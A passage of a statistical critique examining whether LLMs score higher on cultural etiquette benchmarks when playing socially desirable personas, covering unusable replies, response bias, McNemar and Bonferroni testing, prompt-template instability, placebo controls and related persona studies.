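The valid-answer rate is the share of replies that the program can read as one of the allowed answers. Suppose 70% of Mistral's valid answers on etiquette are correct, with or without a persona. A valid-answer rate of 17.8% would then give the baseline score of 12.46% (0.178 × 0.70). A rate of 45% would give the cleaner persona's 31.49%, and a rate of 64.2% would give the engineer persona's 44.96%, Mistral's best score on EtiCor. The differences among the three scores, including the engineer's 13.5-point lead over the cleaner, would come entirely from the valid-answer rate and not from knowledge of etiquette.

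The 70% is invented, and the paper reports no valid-answer rates, so we can't tell how much of the real gap arises this way. But the baseline limits how many of Mistral's replies can have been valid. If the valid ones were at least as accurate as coin flips, they made up no more than a quarter of the total. By the same reasoning, no more than half were valid on NormAd, where Mistral scored 16.52% and random guessing scores 33%.

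The layout of the prompt may be part of the reason. Rao and colleagues, whose Mistral model of the same size scored over 50%, listed the options after the story and ended the prompt with a cue for the answer. Kamruzzaman and colleagues put the options before the story and ended with the question. The cue may have made short, readable replies more likely, though the two teams may also have used different releases of the model.

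It is less clear why the model gives more usable replies as an engineer than as a cleaner. The extra text in the persona template doesn't explain it, since the persona "a human" raised Mistral's EtiCor score by less than two points. The model may write more tersely as an engineer than in other roles. Reading fifty unusable replies from each persona would probably show the reason.

### Empty answers on a test of Igbo culture

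Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) counted the unusable replies in their study, *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* They gave eight models 296 multiple-choice questions about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, in English and in Igbo, with no persona and with ten personas, such as a professor or a widowed woman from a particular state.

Two of the models, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, reason at length before they answer. The researchers had limited each response to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the reasoning, which often used up all 300 and left the reply empty.

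GPT-OSS 20B returned nothing in 11,826 of 19,536 replies (60.5%), and the researchers scored these as wrong. When it did answer, it was right 97.0% of the time. Its reported accuracy was 45.9% without a persona and 37.4% with one, and the drop was statistically significant for all ten personas. This drop may reflect more missing answers rather than less cultural knowledge. If the model was 97% accurate on valid answers in both conditions, a fall in the valid-answer rate from about 47% to 39% would explain the entire drop. The significance tests don't rule this out, because missing and wrong answers received the same score.

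The larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, had left 5,640 replies empty. Uzor and colleagues asked those questions again with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and every reply contained a valid answer. With these answers included, the average persona score was within 0.3 points of the baseline, and none of the ten personas differed significantly from it. The researchers couldn't repeat the smaller model's questions because the provider no longer offered that model on the same service, and they drew no conclusions about its cultural competence.

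The 97.0% probably overstates GPT-OSS 20B's knowledge, because the model is more likely to answer within 300 tokens when a question needs little reasoning. The larger model answered every question and scored about 90%. Comparing personas by accuracy on valid answers is therefore fair only if the model answers much the same questions under each persona.

A score below chance is a good warning sign of unusable replies. On questions in Igbo with English instructions, GPT-OSS 20B scored 12.9%, where guessing among four options would score 25%. But unusable replies can also distort scores well above chance. If one reply in ten is unusable, a model with 70% accuracy on valid answers scores 63%, which looks ordinary on EtiCor. That seven-point drop is larger than most of the gaps between personas in the norm study, so the valid-answer rate should be reported with every score.

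### Leaning towards "yes"

Even when every reply is valid, one persona may say "yes" more readily than another. This is response bias, a tendency to give a particular answer whatever the question. To measure it on a yes/no test, we need two rates. The hit rate is the share of acceptable items that the model answers "yes" to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unacceptable items that it answers "yes" to.

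Suppose 60% of the items on a test are acceptable. Persona A accepts items more readily, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Persona B is stricter, with rates of 60% and 20%. A's accuracy is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 72%. B's is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80, or 68%.

| | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy if 60% of items are acceptable | 72% | 68% |
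| Accuracy if 40% of items are acceptable | 68% | 72% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A leads by four points only because the test contains more acceptable than unacceptable items. If the proportions were reversed, B would lead by four points.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by giving both kinds of item equal weight. It averages the hit rate and the share of unacceptable items that the model correctly rejects. These rates are 80% and 60% for A and 60% and 80% for B, so both score 70%. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50%, however many acceptable items the test contains.

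The other measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from the psychology of perception. It assumes that the model assigns each item a level of acceptability and answers "yes" when that level is above some cutoff. The levels for acceptable items form a bell curve, and those for unacceptable items form another of the same width, centered lower. d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. An easy-going persona lowers the cutoff but doesn't move the curves, so d′ stays the same.

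To calculate d′, we convert each rate to a position on the standard bell curve, written *z*, and subtract: d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate). For A, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), and for B it is 0.25 − (−0.84). Both come to about 1.1, so the two personas are equally good at telling acceptable behaviour from unacceptable.

The two measures don't always agree. If a third persona had the same d′ but said yes so readily that its hit rate was 95%, its false-alarm rate would be about 71% and its balanced accuracy only 62%. Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix of items in the test, but an extreme cutoff still lowers it. But d′ depends on the assumption about bell curves, and it becomes infinite when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

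### What yes-saying does to real scores

EtiCor shows how much difference the correction can make. Dwivedi and colleagues published only accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of acceptable sentences a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. We can estimate hit and false-alarm rates from these two figures and the proportion of acceptable sentences in each region.

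For North America and Europe, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 62% and an F1 of 0.75. That implies that it answered "yes" to about 83% of the acceptable sentences and 84% of the unacceptable ones. For India the rates are about 82% and 81%. So GPT-3.5 approved of roughly five sentences in six in both regions, with almost no regard for whether they were right. The same calculation for all three models gives:

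| Model | Accuracy: North America and Europe | India | Balanced accuracy: North America and Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| Delphi | 78% | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| Falcon-40B | 74% | 71% | 78% | 71% |

Rounding in the published figures could move the balanced scores by a few points, and Falcon's many abstentions on India make its score there less certain. Even so, balancing removes GPT-3.5's ten-point lead and Delphi's seven-point lead on Western etiquette, while Falcon's lead grows. Western training data may well explain Falcon's result, but the larger share of acceptable sentences in the Western set is enough to explain the other two models' leads.

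NormAd has three labels, so d′ doesn't apply directly, but balanced accuracy still works. It is the average of a model's accuracy on "yes", "no" and "neutral" stories. Rao and colleagues found that the better models did best on "yes" stories. On neutral stories these models averaged only 42%, even with the relevant norm in the prompt. Llama 2 70B, an older model, averaged 34% across the three labels with only the country name in the prompt, about what it would get by giving every story the same answer. With the norm in the prompt, it averaged 69%.

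For the personas in the norm study, we can only estimate how many answers would have to change from "no" to "yes" to produce the gaps. Suppose a persona changes the answer for the same share of acceptable and unacceptable items. On EtiCor, where 58% of sentences are acceptable, ten extra "yes" answers per hundred items would raise accuracy by 1.6 points, enough to produce many of the study's smaller gaps. GPT-4o-mini's 3.18-point gap between the able-bodied and disabled personas would need about twenty extra "yes" answers per hundred, a shift that would be easy to notice in the replies.

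The three labels in NormAd are nearly equal in number, so the same ten extra answers would add only about 0.3 points. Such a uniform shift can't explain Gemma's 3.76-point gap between the thin and fat personas. But a persona could still lower accuracy by that much if it pushed the model to an extreme, as the one with the 95% hit rate did, or made it answer "neutral" to nearly everything.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues reported only overall accuracy, so readers cannot check any of these possibilities from their tables. Readers would also need the number of "yes", "no" and "neutral" replies the model gave under each persona to the stories with each gold label, which is a small addition.

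## Testing whether a gap exceeds chance and prompt wording

A gap that remains after checking for refusals, unusable replies and yes-saying may still be due to chance or prompt wording. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.43 percentage points higher on NormAd when playing an attractive person than when playing an unattractive one, a difference of about 37 of 2,600 stories. A different set of stories or another persona template might have reversed the order. A significance test can assess whether the gap might be due to the choice of stories, but to check the effect of the template, researchers have to repeat the experiment with differently worded prompts.

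### McNemar's test

Both personas answer the same stories, and on many of them both are right or both are wrong. Those stories can't show which persona does better, so McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947) uses only the discordant items, which one persona gets right and the other gets wrong.

Let *b* be the number of stories that only the attractive persona gets right, and *c* the number that only the unattractive persona gets right. If the two were equally good, each discordant story would be like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* would be about equal. The test measures how far apart they are:

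χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The 1 is a continuity correction. It is needed because counts are whole numbers while the chi-squared curve is smooth, and without it researchers would judge slightly too many gaps to be real. The curve is used to convert χ² into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the personas were equally good. A χ² of 3.84 gives a p-value of 0.05, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

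For GPT-4o-mini, *b* − *c* is 37, but the accuracy figures don't reveal *b* + *c*. Here are two possibilities:

| | Few discordant items | Many discordant items |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attractive persona right (*b*) | 119 | 319 |
| Only the unattractive persona right (*c*) | 82 | 282 |
| Discordant items (*b* + *c*) | 201 | 601 |
| Difference (*b* − *c*) | 37 | 37 |
| χ² | 36² / 201 = 6.45 | 36² / 601 = 2.16 |
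| p-value | about 0.01 | about 0.14 |

The gap is 1.43 points in both columns, but it is significant in only one. It is significant when there are fewer than about 340 discordant items, or 13% of the stories. The published accuracies don't show how many there were. A test that ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of stories would give a p-value of about 0.30.

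### Gaps that are significant whatever the discordant count

For some gaps we don't need the discordant count, because even the largest possible count would leave χ² above 3.84. The next table gives that limit on NormAd for the five pairs that best fit the claim and the two models whose scores are least in doubt.

| Pair | Gemma: lead in stories | Significant up to about | GPT-4o-mini: lead in stories | Significant up to about |
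|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive / unattractive | 106 | any number | 37 | 340 discordant items |
| Thin / fat | 99 | any number | 83 | 1,750 |
| Able-bodied / physically disabled | 44 | 480 | 147 | any number |
| Light-skinned / dark-skinned | 23 | 125 | 49 | 600 |
| Upper-class / lower-class | 5 | never significant | 43 | 460 |

Three of the ten gaps are significant no matter how often the personas disagreed. GPT-4o-mini's gap between the thin and fat personas is almost certainly significant too, since it would lose significance only if the two personas disagreed on at least two-thirds of the stories. Gemma's social-class gap can't be significant, because χ² would be only 3.2 even if the upper-class persona had answered all five discordant stories correctly. Whether the other five gaps are significant depends on data that only the researchers have.

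The formula assumes one answer per persona per story, but the study's scores are averages over three templates. A proper analysis would either run the test separately for each template or compare each story's average score under the two personas. Averaging wouldn't change the conclusion that the social-class gap could be due to chance, or that three other gaps clearly exceed chance.

Much smaller gaps can reach significance on EtiCor, which has far more items. A one-point lead there is about 363 sentences, and it is significant unless the two personas differ on more than nine sentences in ten. But with that many items, a test will also detect gaps too small to matter, so papers need to report the size of a gap alongside its p-value.

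### Fourteen false alarms

Comparing all 34 personas with the no-persona baseline in each of the eight combinations of model and dataset takes 272 tests. At a 5% significance threshold, about 14 of these tests would be significant on average even if personas had no effect (272 × 0.05 = 13.6). The tests share questions and models, which doesn't change this average but would tend to make the false positives cluster, so a reader could easily mistake several in one model for a pattern.

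The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 272 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0002, and χ² has to reach 14. GPT-4o-mini's attractiveness gap would not be significant at that threshold, even with only 201 discordant items. Its 147-story gap between the able-bodied and disabled personas would be significant if at most about 1,500 stories were discordant.

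This correction is severe, but researchers can make it much less so by naming a few pairs in advance. Five pairs in eight combinations make 40 tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00125 for each test. If researchers choose the pairs after seeing the scores, they should correct for every pair they could have chosen. With 34 personas, that means 561 pairs, or 4,488 tests across the eight combinations.

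Multiple testing doesn't explain the study's results as a whole. Kamruzzaman and colleagues marked 66 of the 112 baseline comparisons in their main table as significant, where chance would produce five or six. They also compared five pairs of personas directly, in all eight combinations, and reported 24 significant results out of 40, where chance would produce two. All but one of the 24 have a p-value below 0.001. If those p-values were sound, they would rule out chance as the explanation.

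### What is wrong with the Kendall tests

The researchers computed their p-values with Kendall's τ (tau), a measure of how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. Accuracy on a single question is either right or wrong, and when both variables have only two values, the usual version of the measure (tau-b) equals φ (phi), the ordinary correlation for a two-by-two table. The significance of φ depends only on its size and the number of observations *n*:

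χ² = *n* × φ²

With a fixed *n*, a larger τ must have a smaller p-value. For the able-bodied and disabled personas on NormAd, the paper lists a τ of 0.213 with a p-value of 0.156 for Gemma, and a τ of 0.10 with a p-value below 0.001 for GPT-4o-mini. These results can't both come from the same 2,600 stories. With that many observations, a τ of 0.213 would give a χ² of about 120 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. Gemma's τ would have a p-value of 0.156 with about 44 observations, while GPT-4o-mini's would need more than a thousand to reach a p-value below 0.001.

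The researchers don't state whether they counted a story, a country, a template or something else as one observation, and no single choice reconciles the two results.

The signs of τ are also wrong. According to the caption, the tests assess whether the first persona in each pair predicts the gold label more accurately than the second. All 40 values of τ are positive, yet the first persona is less accurate in 12 of the 40 comparisons. If τ correlated persona with correctness, those 12 values would be negative and most of the others would be far smaller than published. GPT-4o-mini's 5.60-point gap, for example, corresponds to a τ of about 0.06. If τ instead correlated one persona's correct answers with the other's, it would normally be positive, because the same stories are easy for both. But it would then measure how much the two personas agree, and a high value would not show which is more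 accurate.

For attractiveness, the paper reports three significant results out of eight: Gemma on NormAd, and Mistral on both datasets. Mistral's accuracy on NormAd is 4.70 points higher with the *unattractive* persona. The other two results support the claim, but Mistral scores below random guessing on EtiCor.

The tests also seem to miss real gaps. Gemma scored 2.02 points higher on EtiCor as an attractive person, a lead of about 730 sentences, but the reported p-value is 0.281. If the two personas answered the full dataset, McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.001 even if they differed on every sentence. The errors therefore don't all favor the claim that socially desirable personas score higher. Until someone reruns the tests on the raw answers, readers are better off ignoring the asterisks and comparing the accuracies.

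### Three templates are too few

McNemar's test is used to judge whether a gap would hold on other questions of the same kind with the same prompt wording, so a gap can be highly significant under one template and absent under another.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested the effect of wording with three prompt templates. They found significant differences between templates for Mistral on both datasets and for Llama on EtiCor, and described the other models as robust. They also considered their models more robust than those in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), an earlier comparison of seven models on seven datasets which found that prompt formulation had a strong influence.

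That check compares each template's accuracy averaged over all 34 personas, so it doesn't test whether the gap between two personas changes with the template. The average could stay the same even if the attractive persona scored higher than the other under two templates and lower under the third. The paper doesn't report the gap for each template, so whether it depends on prompt wording is unknown.

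Even with those figures, three templates would provide only weak evidence. If each template were equally likely to favour either persona, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. Six templates would agree by chance about 3% of the time, so six is the minimum for significance at the 5% level if we count only which persona each template favours. Other studies have used more than three. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) collected nine common ways of writing a sociodemographic persona from the literature, including direct address, an interview format and a name such as "Ms. Garcia", and compared them for 15 demographic groups. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) used ten persona wordings in each of three tones.

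### *Persona Non Grata*: 48 ways to run one experiment

The most systematic test of this kind is *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026), which tried 41 personas on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions in 48 settings. The settings combined four persona templates, four ways of asking the question, and three temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). The norm study also used two of the persona templates, the one about mirroring a persona's "knowledge and abilities" and "Adopt the identity of". The questions included 525 from NormAd, seven for each country, along with questions on school and university subjects and everyday social reasoning. The five models were small and downloadable, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

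They measured instability in three ways, each of which is zero for a perfectly stable model.

- **Accuracy instability** is the average difference in a persona's accuracy between two settings, in percentage points. A persona that scores 60%, 62% and 67% in three settings has differences of 2, 5 and 7 points, so its instability is 4.7. The researchers then average over personas.
- **Outcome instability** concerns the ranking of the personas. It takes the standard deviation of each persona's rank across settings, giving more weight to settings in which the personas' scores are far apart. The average over personas is then multiplied by the typical spread of their scores, so that reshuffling among near-ties counts for little. The result has no natural unit and is useful only for comparing models.
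- **Question instability** looks at which questions a persona gets right. It is 1 minus the number of questions right in every setting divided by the number right in at least one. If a persona gets 60 questions right every time and 80 at least once, the instability is 25%.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy instability | Outcome instability | Question instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% |
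| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% |

An accuracy instability of one to three points is about the size of most gaps between personas in the norm study. That alone doesn't make a gap unreliable, since a change of setting may raise or lower both personas' scores together. The last column makes the models look less stable than they are, because a question must be right in all 48 settings to count as stable. When Guerra-Solano and Li used only 12 of the settings, the largest model's figure fell from 52.8% to 32.1%.

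The ranking of personas matters most for the claim about desirability. The researchers compared a stable setting with an unstable one. In the stable setting, the temperature was zero, the template contained only the persona, and the model had to reply with just the option number. In the unstable setting, the temperature was 1, the template was "Adopt the identity of", and the model had to explain its reasoning with its persona in mind. The highest- and lowest-scoring personas differed between the two settings, as did the spread of scores. Each experiment on its own would therefore have led to a different conclusion about which group was the victim of bias.

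This comparison changes three things at once and uses settings from opposite ends of the range. Because the 41 personas score close together, a small change can also put a different one first. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust any claim about which persona is best or worst, such as the man's last place in some columns of the norm study. It is weaker evidence that a particular pair, such as thin and fat, would change order.

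Part of the instability is the familiar problem of unreadable replies, which Guerra-Solano and Li scored as wrong. They concluded that such replies were too few to explain the differences in performance. Their own figures for the smaller Qwen model suggest otherwise:

| Persona template | Unreadable replies | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on readable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persona alone | 13.2% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
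| "You are" and the persona | 16.1% | 45.1% | 53.8% |
| "Adopt the identity of" | 20.5% | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| "Mirror the knowledge and abilities" | 25.5% | 40.5% | 54.4% |

When only readable replies are counted, the six-point range in reported accuracy shrinks to less than one point, and the 11-point range across the four ways of putting the question shrinks to about three. The readable replies may cover somewhat different questions in each row, but the simplest explanation is that the longer templates disrupted the format of this model's answers far more than their content. In the three larger models, at most about 3% of replies were unreadable under any template, so their instability has another cause.

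The wording of the task question mattered more than the persona template, and temperature mattered least. This is a problem for the norm study, which varied that wording only in the no-persona baseline.

### Evidence on the other side

Instability averaged over all 5,000 questions probably overstates the problem for NormAd. Questions about culture and history were among the most stable of the ten categories on nearly every measure and model, while mathematics and everyday social reasoning were the least stable. Guerra-Solano and Li suspect that the training data covers history and culture better.

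Larger models were also generally steadier, and the norm study's Gemma and GPT-4o-mini results come from more capable models than most of these. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was an exception, with slightly higher accuracy and outcome instability than the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers attribute this to the larger model gaining more from explaining its reasoning.

Personas also change a model's answers beyond its usual inconsistency. In a separate analysis, Guerra-Solano and Li held the setting fixed and changed only the persona. The personas often got different questions right, even in the larger models and even when the personas had similar accuracy. The gender personas agreed with one another less than the age personas did. The correct answers don't depend on who is replying, so Guerra-Solano and Li regard these differences as a form of bias that accuracy scores hide.

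That finding confirms that the choice of persona affects answers, but it also means that many items may be discordant. The more discordant items there are, the larger a gap must be to reach significance in McNemar's test.

### House numbers and favourite planets

If a persona changes a model's answers, the cause may be the identity or just the extra words in the prompt. Medical trials give some patients a placebo to separate a drug's effect from the effect of being treated. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to prompts in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*

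The researchers wrote prompts that each gave one detail about an imagined person. Four kinds of detail were cultural: a country, a name, a food and a word for a relative. Five were controls with little or no link to any region: a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 versions, such as house numbers 8, 14 and 44, and each version appeared in five wordings. The researchers tested Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of four datasets, including EtiCor, and collected 270,000 replies per model.

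To measure sensitivity, they counted how many of the five wordings led to each answer for a given question and detail, then calculated how much those counts varied over the 30 versions. A model's answers should vary most when cultural details are paired with cultural questions, and hardly at all when only a house number changes. GPT-4 came closest to that pattern. The other three models' answers varied about as much with the controls as with the cultural details. Llama's answers about etiquette were unexpectedly sensitive to the person's favourite programming language, and Mistral's to the person's hobby.

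Llama's answers also changed on science questions, where culture should be irrelevant. Mentioning India changed 7 of 50 answers (14%), mentioning biryani changed 14 (28%), and some details changed 15 (30%). Not every changed answer is a discordant item, because a model can swap one wrong answer for another. Still, the figures show that discordance above 13%, the break-even point for GPT-4o-mini's attractiveness gap, would not be unusual for models of that period.

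The study is limited as evidence about desirability because it used a small sample of fifty questions per dataset and measured how much answers changed, not whether they got better or worse. A house number could change many answers at random without affecting accuracy. In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues limited their warning to models that aren't stable under arbitrary cues, and noted that some of the supposedly neutral datasets contain culturally sensitive questions.

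A second placebo test, in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), had more mixed results. Researchers had GPT-4o and Claude rate texts using prompts that included demographic details, irrelevant details or neither. Some irrelevant details shifted the ratings more than demographic ones did, but only the demographic shifts followed a consistent pattern. So the size of a change can't show that an identity caused it, and consistency in one direction is better evidence.

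The norm study has only one control persona, "a human", so it can't show how far apart two arbitrary personas can score. A stricter control would compare pairs such as "a person who lives at number 8" and "a person who lives at number 44". Thirty house numbers make 435 pairs, and their gaps in accuracy would show how much arbitrary wording can affect a given model. If the attractive persona's lead over the unattractive one were larger than 95% of those gaps, it would be hard to attribute to different wording alone.

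### One identity, several signals

The phrase that names the identity can matter as much as the template around it. The norm study provides some evidence of this, since "dark-skinned" and "Black" had different effects, as did "upper-class" and "high-income". Two studies from January 2026 tested this directly, but both concern the user's identity, so they apply to role-playing personas only by analogy.

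*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts. It signalled the user's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female) through a first name, an explicit statement, an earlier conversation or, for race only, a dialect. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answers didn't depend on race or gender.

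How a user's group was signalled affected the models' answers more than which group it was. The shifts in a model's answers had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White users signalled in the same way, but only about 0.66 between users of the same race signalled in different ways. Racial gaps were measured for three kinds of advice in three models, which made nine combinations. In eight of the nine, at least two signals gave gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight. A researcher who relied on one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the gap 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

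Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, but only about 10% of the time from dialect. OLMo never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect affected its advice more than the other models' advice. An apparent racial gap can therefore arise from how a sentence is written, even when the model shows no sign of having guessed the user's race.

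The other study, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), used six signals and seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. It tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, or 24 combinations, at a stricter threshold of 1%. A name in the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) produced significant differences in 1 of the 24 combinations, while an explicit statement in the user's message produced them in 20. Real conversation histories, the most natural signal, produced them in 9, and another signal gave the same set of differences in only 2 of those 9.

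The direction of the gap could also change with the prompt. When models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, they tended to be more accurate for Black users than for White users if the prompt used conversation histories, and less accurate if it stated the user's race explicitly.

Weeber and colleagues also report that the six signals agree closely overall, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. Those correlations cover every question, and most answers depend far more on the question than on the user. Two signals can therefore correlate strongly and still produce different results for a gap of two points, since a gap that small comes from a few answers in a hundred.

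The norm study's personas are explicit statements, the type of signal that produced the most differences here. Explicit statements make sense in a study of role-playing, where the instruction has to name the role. But the result for "an unattractive person" might not hold for "a plain-looking person", or for a character whose looks have to be inferred from a description.

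## Whether the pattern appears on other benchmarks and newer models

The norm study's clearest gaps were between personas that differ in a physical trait, such as disability, body size, looks or skin tone. If models generally score higher when playing people whom society values more, similar gaps should appear on tests of chemistry or law, where knowing about manners doesn't help. Researchers have tested personas on many such subjects since 2023. But few used matched pairs in which one persona was clearly more socially desirable than the other, so most of their results show only that personas can change a score.

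### Disability and exam questions

Kamruzzaman and colleagues took their templates from *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023). *Bias Runs Deep* tested GPT-3.5 on 24 datasets as it played each of 19 personas. Twenty-two of the datasets came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to law. The other two covered Python programming and sports. Each score is an average over three templates and three runs per template.

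The model scored 33% lower on average when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied person, and the gap was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. The 33% is a relative drop, such as from 60% correct to 40%. GPT-4o-mini's 5.60-point gap between the same two personas on NormAd is a relative drop of about 10%.

Abstentions made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors. In one, the model wrote that, as a physically disabled person, it could not do mathematical calculations. But when the researchers asked it directly, without a persona, it replied that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

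Abstentions that frequent could explain nearly all of the gap. If the able-bodied persona answered every question and got 60% right, the disabled persona would have got 40% right, abstained on 35% and got 25% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered would then be 62% (40 out of 65), slightly better than the able-bodied persona's. Starting from 50% or 70% gives a similar result. However, the disabled persona may have skipped the harder questions, which would raise its accuracy on the ones it answered.

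To check for errors beyond abstentions, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions both had answered. The disability gap shrank, but some other gaps stayed large. On college mathematics, the Trump-supporter persona still scored 39% lower than the Obama-supporter persona, though that dataset has only 99 questions. The prompt probably encouraged abstentions too, because its instruction to show work left the model room to explain why it couldn't answer, whereas in the norm study the model was asked for a single word.

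The other personas are harder to rank by desirability. "A woman" scored highest of the 19, but neither it nor "a man" differed significantly from "a human", so its first place means little. The Jewish persona outscored the Christian one on science, mathematics and computing, and the atheist outscored the religious person on natural science and computing. Desirability does not obviously predict these results, since Christians are the majority in the United States and atheism is not widely prized there. Gupta and colleagues think the results follow stereotypes about which groups are clever. Such stereotypes would also predict the disability gap, without any general preference for people of high standing.

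The researchers repeated the experiment on three other models with 12 personas, one template and one run. On GPT-4-Turbo, five of the 12 personas scored significantly differently from "a human": the disabled, religious and atheist personas and the supporters of both politicians. The disability gap was far smaller than on GPT-3.5. It was also smaller on Llama 2 70B, but gender mattered more on that model, and two gender personas differed significantly on 13 datasets. The newer November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had larger drops in score than the June version used in the main experiment.

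### The widest of 13,041 gaps

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested 162 personas on seven models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to GPT-4. Three of its datasets have gold labels: MMLU, TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite popular misconceptions) and BBQ (questions about short scenes that invite stereotyped answers).

The largest gap between two personas was 38.56 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. The asexual person persona scored highest and the "person with fascism ideology" scored lowest. But this is the most extreme of the 13,041 possible pairs among 162 personas, from one model on one dataset, and the two personas are far from a matched pair. Averaged over the three datasets, GPT-3.5's widest gap was 20.77 points. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.58 points.

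Luz de Araujo and Roth also looked for persona rankings that the models shared, and a few fit the claim about desirability. On MMLU, average scores rose with the persona's level of education, and the man and woman personas outscored the non-binary and transgender ones. Other rankings don't fit the claim, such as those on TruthfulQA, where the middle-class persona outscored those of other social classes and the atheist persona outscored every religious one.

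On BBQ, several less privileged personas did better than more privileged ones. The researchers ranked all personas, their controls and the no-persona baseline by accuracy, 193 entries in total:

| Persona | Rank on BBQ |
|---|---|
| Bisexual person | 3 |
| Transgender person | 11 |
| Gay person | 17 |
| Black person | 24 |
| White person | 42 |
| Woman | 123 |
| No persona | 127 |
| Christian | 162 |
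| Man | 167 |

Response bias probably explains at least part of this. In half of the BBQ questions, the scene doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". The non-binary persona chose "unknown" more often than any other gender persona, and the gay, bisexual and other queer personas chose it more often than the straight one. A persona that makes a model more cautious will raise its score on this test if the model otherwise guesses too readily, but the same caution would lower it on a test without unanswerable questions.

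Refusals also varied with the persona's race and the wording used for it. "Black person" had the highest refusal rate of the race personas in five of the seven models. Its average across all seven was 9.0%, compared with 4.3% for "white person". A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model refused 28.7% of the time as a "black person" but 3.0% as an "african-american person".

As controls, Luz de Araujo and Roth used "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. Most of these scored close to the no-persona baseline, while scores for the social personas varied more, so the identities had an effect beyond that of rewording the prompt. The test was limited, though, because all 30 controls describe the same friendly, competent role.

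### Almost no gaps on MMLU

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B on 100 questions from each of 18 MMLU subjects. The personas differed in sex, ethnicity or type of migrant (expatriate, migrant or refugee). The researchers compared every pair of personas within a group, separately for each subject and model, which took 720 McNemar tests in total. Five tests were significant, and two remained so after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers called the differences negligible and mostly random.

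Only five results were significant, far fewer than the 36 expected by chance at a 5% threshold, which suggests that the tests were too weak to find much. With 100 questions, McNemar's test with the continuity correction can't detect a gap of less than six points. A six-point gap is significant only if the personas disagree on exactly six questions and the same persona is right on all six. In the norm study, no matched pair outside Mistral had a gap that large.

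Combining the subjects reveals smaller gaps. The next table averages the published scores over all 1,800 questions for two of the models.

| Persona | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| Female | 66.8% | 70.2% |
| Male | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| White | 66.4% | 69.7% |
| Black | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| Hispanic | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| Asian | 66.1% | 69.9% |
| Expatriate | 66.9% | 70.6% |
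| Migrant | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| Refugee | 67.6% | 69.5% |

All the personas score within 1.5 points of one another on Claude and within 1.1 points on GPT-4o mini. The expatriate outscores the refugee on GPT-4o mini but scores lower than the refugee on Claude, and the order of the White and Black personas also reverses between the two models. The combined scores therefore support the researchers' conclusion better than their significance tests do.

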